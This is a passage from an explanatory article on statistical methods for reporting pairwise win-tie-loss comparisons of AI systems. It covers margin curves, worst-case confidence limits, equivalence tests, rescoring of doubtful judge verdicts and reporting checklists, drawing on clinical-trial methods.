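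The 2020 paper also warns against dividing wins minus losses by the number of decisive comparisons, as *ACADATA* does, and calling the result a net benefit. In the example, this would give −20% instead of −15% at m = 1, and +100% instead of +30% at m = 2. The test for any difference is still valid without the ties. It divides W − L by √(W + L), which gives −3.5 at m = 1 and 11.0 at m = 2, both well beyond 1.96 in absolute value.

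All of these formulas assume that prompts are independent. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *What Proves You Wrong*, had four AI models propose a research test for each of 200 small groups of papers, which gave six pairs of proposals per group. They estimated uncertainty with a bootstrap, which repeats the analysis on many new samples drawn from the data. Drawing whole groups instead of single pairs made the confidence intervals 11–27% wider but did not change the ranking. Prompts about the same document, or several turns of one conversation, should also be drawn as whole groups.

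### Reading the whole curve

A 95% interval at each margin doesn't give 95% confidence in the whole curve, because each extra margin is another chance for an interval to miss the true value. *A Pairwise Differencing Distribution Regression Approach for Network Models* (2026) tested this in simulations of a method that estimates a separate effect at each threshold of an outcome. The chance that all the ordinary intervals contained their true values was below 95%, and it fell further as the number of thresholds grew. Wider bands that account for correlation between the estimates kept that chance at or near 95%.

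A scale from 1 to 5 has only four possible margins, so a crude correction is practical. Multiplying the standard error by 2.5 instead of 1.96 keeps the chance that any of the four intervals misses its true value to about 5%. The intervals in the example become −26% to −4% and +24% to +36%, so the reversal holds. These intervals are wider than necessary because neighbouring margins use many of the same wins and losses.

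An evaluator needs the wider bands if they choose the range of margins after looking at the curve, for example to claim that A leads at every margin of two levels or more. The ordinary interval is enough if they fixed m = 2 in advance and claim only that A is ahead at that margin.

### A claim about every acceptable margin

A clinical team that can't agree on one margin can list several acceptable rules in advance, and Li and colleagues turn that list into a single test. The team calculates a lower confidence limit under each rule and reports the smallest limit. If even that is above zero, the treatment is ahead under every rule on the list. For paired prompts, the quantity is

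smallest value of N(m) − 1.96 × SE(m) over the acceptable margins.

In the 400-prompt example, with margins 1 and 2 acceptable, A's lower limits are −23% and +26%, so the reported figure for A is −23%. B's lower limits are +7% and −34%, so the reported figure for B is −34%. These results don't show that either system is better at both margins.

The claim that A is ahead at every acceptable margin doesn't need a correction for multiple testing, although testing many margins usually does. If the claim is false, there is at least one acceptable margin where A isn't truly ahead. To make the claim wrongly, the evaluator must find A ahead at every margin, including that one, where the chance of a false positive is at most 2.5%. Adding margins can only make the claim harder to reach. The claim that A is ahead at *some* acceptable margin does need a correction, because three independent tests of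 equal systems would produce at least one false lead for A 7.3% of the time.

An ordinary interval around the lowest estimate across margins ignores the fact that which margin comes out lowest depends partly on chance. The lowest estimate also tends to be too low. In Li and colleagues' simulations with no real effect and 150 patients per group, it averaged 2.35 percentage points below zero.

Their trials compare every treated patient with every control patient, so each patient appears in many pairs, and the standard error has to account for that. An AI evaluation that compares two answers to the same prompt should use the paired formula above. The reasoning about the smallest limit still applies, because it requires only a valid lower limit at each margin.

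### What the stronger claim costs

Li and colleagues simulated trials with three outcomes. Death always ranked first, hospital stays and quality of life could follow in either order, and the quality-of-life score had three possible thresholds, which makes six rules. The next table shows how often the worst-case method declared a benefit, and how often a conventional analysis using only one rule did.

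| True effect | Patients per group | Worst case over six rules | One chosen rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak benefit under all six | 150 | 9.7% | 21.5% |
| Weak benefit under all six | 300 | 19.3% | 37.6% |
| Strong benefit under all six | 150 | 61.9% | 72.9% |
| Strong benefit under all six | 300 | 92.0% | 95.2% |
| Slight harm under one, benefit under five | 300 | 2.3% | 40.8% |
| Harm or benefit depending on the order | 300 | 0.0% | 37.4% |

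The method misses about half of the results that a single rule would have found when the benefit is weak, but it loses little power when the benefit is strong and there are enough patients. In exchange, it protects against the error shown in the last two rows, where the single-rule analysis was right about its own rule but a reader would have been wrong to take it as proof of a general benefit.

For AI evaluations the cost comes mainly from the largest margin on the list. In the earlier bell-curve example, A's answers were half a level better on average, with a standard deviation of one level, and A was truly ahead at every margin. This is roughly how many prompts an evaluator needs for an 80% chance that the lower limit at a given margin is above zero:

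| Margin | Net win rate | Prompts needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24.2% | 43 |
| 2 | 6.1% | 150 |
| 3 | 0.6% | 1,400 |

Adding a margin of 3 to the list can therefore make a true claim fail the test. A margin so large that neither system ever wins always makes the claim fail, because the net win rate there is exactly zero. The list should contain only defensible margins and stop before wins become too rare to count.

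A list of thresholds can also miss values where the result changes sign. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, treatment raised quality of life slightly for half the patients, lowered it moderately for 35% and raised it a lot for 15%. The net benefit was positive at thresholds of 0.25, 0.75 and 1.25, with a minimum of 0.016. When they checked 101 thresholds across the same range, the minimum was −0.011, at a threshold near 0.65. They used five million simulated pairs, so the negative value isn't sampling noise.

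A team needs to test every margin it calls acceptable, whether that means three thresholds or a whole range. A range of whole-number levels is simple to test because there are no margins between the steps. For a continuous score such as BLEU, the win, tie and loss counts change only where the margin passes an observed score difference, so the evaluator can check the ends of the range and every observed difference inside it.

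### The method on a real trial

Li and colleagues also reanalysed ACTG 175, an HIV trial from the 1990s. They compared 524 patients who took zidovudine and zalcitabine with 532 who took zidovudine alone. The outcomes were the changes in CD4 and CD8 immune cell counts after 20 weeks. They compared pairs of patients on one outcome first and used the other only for pairs that tied. A win required a difference of at least 25, 50 or 75 cells per cubic millimetre. The table gives the net benefit of the two-drug treatment, with the lower confidence limit in brackets.

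| Order | Threshold 25 | Threshold 50 | Threshold 75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CD4 first | 15.6% (8.8%) | 12.3% (5.5%) | 9.1% (2.4%) |
| CD8 first | −3.9% (−10.8%) | −2.8% (−9.7%) | −1.9% (−8.8%) |

The smallest lower limit is −10.8%, so the data don't support a benefit under every one of the six rules. The order of the outcomes caused this, since the threshold changed the size of the net benefit but never its sign. The CD8-first results don't show harm either, because none of them differs from zero by more than chance could explain.

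The answer also depends heavily on which rules the team accepts. A team that accepted only the CD4-first rules would report a smallest limit of +2.4% and conclude that two drugs were better. Li and colleagues chose the rules long after the trial and call the thresholds illustrative, so their reanalysis demonstrates the method and shouldn't change anyone's view of the drugs.

### How large must the overall gap be?

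An interval that excludes zero shows which system is ahead, but the lead may still be too small to matter. Huang (2026), in *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?*, therefore calls one AI agent better than another only if the interval for the system-level gap excludes zero and the gap is at least two percentage points. Two points is the default when nobody has worked out the cost of switching systems, and a threshold based on real costs takes precedence.

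Huang applied the rule to SWE-bench Verified, a test in which agents fix 500 real software faults from 12 code repositories. With each repository weighted equally, Huang found a clear winner in only 5 of the 45 pairs among the top ten entries. In 39 pairs the interval included zero or the gap was under two points, and in one the conclusion depended on how much weight each repository got. When Huang used intervals wide enough to cover all 45 comparisons at once, no gap was distinguishable from zero. Two of the entries had raw scores of 79.2% and 78.8%, a difference of two faults.

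Huang's two-point minimum applies to the estimated gap, not to the lower limit of its interval. A gap of 2.5 points with an interval from 0.3 to 4.7 would pass, although the true gap could be well below two. Someone who must be sure of a two-point advantage needs the whole interval to lie above two.

The rule doesn't resolve the conflict in the 400-prompt example. B leads by 15 points at m = 1 and A leads by 30 at m = 2, so each passes easily at one margin.

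Claiming that two systems are *equally* good takes different evidence, because failing to find a difference may only mean that the test was too small. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, applies the usual remedy to AI models that engineers have shrunk to run more cheaply. The evaluator declares the largest gap that would still count as equal and checks that a 90% interval lies entirely inside it. For an 80% chance of success when the true gap is zero, the number of prompts needed is

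n = 6.18 × (w + l) / g²,

where g is the largest acceptable gap and w + l is the share of prompts on which the systems differ. Two shrunken versions of one model scored within 0.58 points of each other on 1,000 maths problems, which looks like equality. But they disagreed on 17.66% of the problems, so showing that they were within two points would have taken 2,730.

The share of decisive prompts, w + l, depends on the margin m. If 75% of prompts are decisive at m = 1, an evaluator needs about 1,855 prompts to show that the net win rate between two systems is within five points of zero. If only 30% are decisive at m = 2, about 742 prompts are enough. Raising the margin therefore makes it easier to declare two systems equal, so a claim of equality has to state both the margin and the five-point bound.

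### Rescoring the doubtful verdicts

Confidence intervals account for the choice of prompts but treat the recorded verdicts as fixed. A rescoring check measures how much the result depends on verdicts that the judge might not repeat. Wang and colleagues showed a judge model each of their 1,200 pairs in both orders. In 250 pairs, the winner changed with the order or at least one verdict was a tie, so they left these pairs out of the main ranking and then added them back in two ways.

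First they scored all 250 as ties. The ranking stayed the same, in the data and in all 10,000 bootstrap samples. This was an easy check to pass, because adding ties to a head-to-head contest doesn't change either side's wins. Then they gave every doubtful pair to the lower-ranked model, which is the worst case for the ranking:

| Higher-ranked and lower-ranked model | Settled verdicts | Doubtful pairs | All doubtful pairs to the lower-ranked model |
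|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90–38 | 72 | 90–110 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, GLM-5 | 143–18 | 39 | 143–57 |
| GLM-5, DeepSeek-V3.2 | 93–46 | 61 | 93–107 |

First and second place swapped, and so did third and fourth, but the top two stayed well ahead of the bottom two. But the worst case is very unlikely. Claude Sonnet 4.6 would need 62 of the 72 doubtful pairs to draw level with GPT-5.2, with GPT-5.2 getting the other ten. Reporting this break-even number is more useful than saying only that the order "can flip".

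A verdict at a given margin is doubtful if it changes when the judge runs again. Suppose a rerun of the 400-prompt example changed 12 outcomes at m = 2 and 20 at m = 1. Even if all 12 were wins for A and the evaluator gives them to B, A still leads 108 to 12 at m = 2. Even if all 20 were wins for B and the evaluator gives them to A, B still leads 160 to 140 at m = 1. The doubtful verdicts therefore can't explain the reversal. It would be a mistake to also reassign all 280 ties at m = 2, since the judge rates the difference as small every time in most of them.

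### What to report

Medicine dealt with a similar problem by agreeing on a checklist. CONSORT lists what the authors of a clinical trial must disclose so that readers can judge the result. Oh (2026), in *Position*, proposes that AI conferences adopt comparable rules for claims that a model is the best, and points out that this takes honest reporting and no new experiments. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) already includes a checklist for leaderboards that compare models on the same questions. A win-tie-loss result needs these entries:

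| What to report | Why a reader needs it |
|---|---|
| The rating scale, and whether the judge rated answers separately or side by side | Two levels on one scale aren't two levels on another |
| The margin and the ground for it | Relevance, noise and human ties can support different margins |
| "At least" or "more than" | On whole-number levels, the two rules are a full level apart |
| The tie rule | It can change the order of several systems |
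| The number of prompts at each level difference | Anyone can then recount at another margin |
| Test–retest disagreement at the chosen margin | It shows how far to trust individual verdicts |
| The margin curve, with intervals | It shows whether the winner depends on the margin |
| Whether the evaluator fixed the margin before seeing results | A margin chosen afterwards may have been chosen for its winner |

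A report with room for only one extra line should give the full distribution of level differences. On a scale from 1 to 5, that is at most nine counts, from −4 to +4. Readers can use them to calculate the net win rate at every margin, the score under any set of weights, and the average difference. Releasing each prompt's result is better still, because it also lets readers allow for related prompts and see where each system fails. Singh makes releasing these results one of five requirements for claims that a shrunken model is as good as the original. Of the 16 such claims Singh examined, none stated in advance how large a gap would count as equal, and none came with results for each question on the tasks concerned.

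The distribution can't show differences that the judge was told to ignore. *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (2026) tested twelve models on questions about Indian financial rules and changed only how much rounding error the judge's instructions allowed (none, 0.1% or 1%). Changing this tolerance moved some models several places in the ranking. A tolerance in the instructions acts as a margin that nobody can undo afterwards, so the report should include the full instructions.

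One figure for test–retest disagreement may not be enough, because the disagreement differed widely between sets of instructions in Yorke's experiment. Yorke recommends choosing a few plausible setups in advance, running each twice, and reporting both the change in the overall score and the share of prompts whose result changed. Anyone reporting on several systems also needs to state how they weighted the pairs. Feng and colleagues, for example, had more comparisons for some pairs of clinical tools than for others and reweighted the pairs to count equally.

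A claim that the margin was chosen before scoring is more credible with a dated record. Lee (2026), in *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type*, describes a rule for deciding when to build software that picks the best AI model for each question. Lee fixed the rule before scoring any answers but acknowledges having no dated file to prove it. A time-stamped plan provides such a record and takes minutes to post. If the margin was chosen later, the report can disclose that so readers can give the other margins more weight.

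### A sample paragraph

A typical summary of the 400-prompt example might read: "System A beat system B, with a net win rate of 30%." That is accurate at m = 2, but it hides the reversal. A fuller version follows, with an invented pilot, date and rerun:

> An AI judge rated answers from systems A and B to 400 prompts separately, from 1 to 5, without being told which system wrote them. A system won a prompt if its answer was rated at least two levels higher. We recorded this margin on 3 March, before running the judge, because editors in a pilot on other prompts needed at least five extra minutes, on average, to fix an answer two levels worse. The net win rate is A's wins minus its losses, divided by all prompts, including ties. A won 120 prompts, tied 280 and lost none, for a net win rate of +30% (95% interval +26% to +34%). With a margin of one level the result reverses, to −15% (−23% to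 −7%), because 180 of the ties become losses. A was two levels better on 120 prompts, equal on 100 and one level worse on 180, an average of +0.15 levels (0.02 to 0.28). When we ran the judge a second time, 3% of outcomes changed at a margin of two levels and 5% at a margin of one. We recommend A where an editor will fix small faults anyway. B gave the better answer more often, and may suit people who use the answers as they are.

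An abstract can state the main point in one sentence, such as "A led by 30 points when a win required two levels and trailed by 15 when it required one."

### Do several margins invite selective reporting?

An evaluator who calculates results at four margins can publish whichever looks best. In the earlier example, the chance of finding a favourable result among three was about 69%, even when the systems were equal. This risk suggests that calculating only one result would be safer.

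An evaluator can mislead readers by leaving out results at other margins. Anyone with the ratings can try other margins in seconds, and a reader who sees only one result can't tell whether that happened. Fixing the main margin in advance and showing the full curve of results across margins removes most of the room to pick a favourable one. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) similarly recommends that researchers testing AI judges collect graded verdicts and apply one published cut-off to every judge, so that nobody can tune the cut-off to flatter a result. It also proves that when two judges each use their own cut-off, the judge that looks more sensitive can be the worse one.

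Lee's study is an example of full reporting when the result is unstable. Fourteen models answered the same 294 questions twice. Across ten reasonable ways of scoring and grouping the answers, five different models came first at least once, and Lee published all ten results. Where a difference was no larger than the changes between two identical runs, Lee called it unresolved but still gave its size and direction so that readers could apply a stricter or looser threshold.

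Full reporting does not stop developers from quoting the best figure in a press release, and a curve without a main result lets readers pick the point they like. The worst-case method can also be abused, since a developer can drop an unfavorable margin from the list and a rival can insist on an absurd one. The list therefore needs a reason for each margin as well as a date.

### Can an average or a statistical model replace the margin?

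Comparing average scores requires no margin, and a practical person may care only about which system is better on average. Oh accepts that averages help people find good models but disputes that they justify claims of general superiority. In about a third of pairs among the top 20 models on MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, the model with the higher average won in at most 60% of subjects. Testing more subjects didn't help, since such pairs were about as common with 7 subjects as with all 57.

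Averages also depend on choices. On a forecasting benchmark that Oh examined, averaging squared errors instead of plain ones let a few badly predicted datasets dominate the result. The share of comparisons that failed at least one of Oh's checks rose from 62% to 75%, with the same models and data. An average of level differences also treats every step on the scale as equal. Someone who can defend that assumption should report the average as the main result, though it still won't show which system gives the better answer more often.

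Ordinal models avoid the assumption of equal steps. They treat the levels as ordered categories and estimate from the data how far apart they are. The usual version for paired comparisons gives A a single advantage, θ, and sets a cut-off c for each margin m, the same for both systems:

P(D ≥ m) = F(θ − c) and P(D ≤ −m) = F(−θ − c),

where F is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. If θ is positive, the first probability is larger than the second at every margin. The model therefore can't represent a reversal. With the common logistic curve for F, it puts A slightly ahead in the 400-prompt example at both margins, even though A has 60 more losses than wins at m = 1.

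Assuming the same effect at every threshold is reasonable when the margin curve stays on one side of zero, and the model then uses the data more efficiently than a count at any single margin. When the curve crosses zero, the winner depends on the margin, but the model still gives one answer because of this assumption. Distribution regression, the method behind the simulations of confidence bands above, estimates a separate effect at each threshold and can be used to test whether those effects are equal. With two systems and no other variables, estimating these effects amounts to drawing the margin curve.
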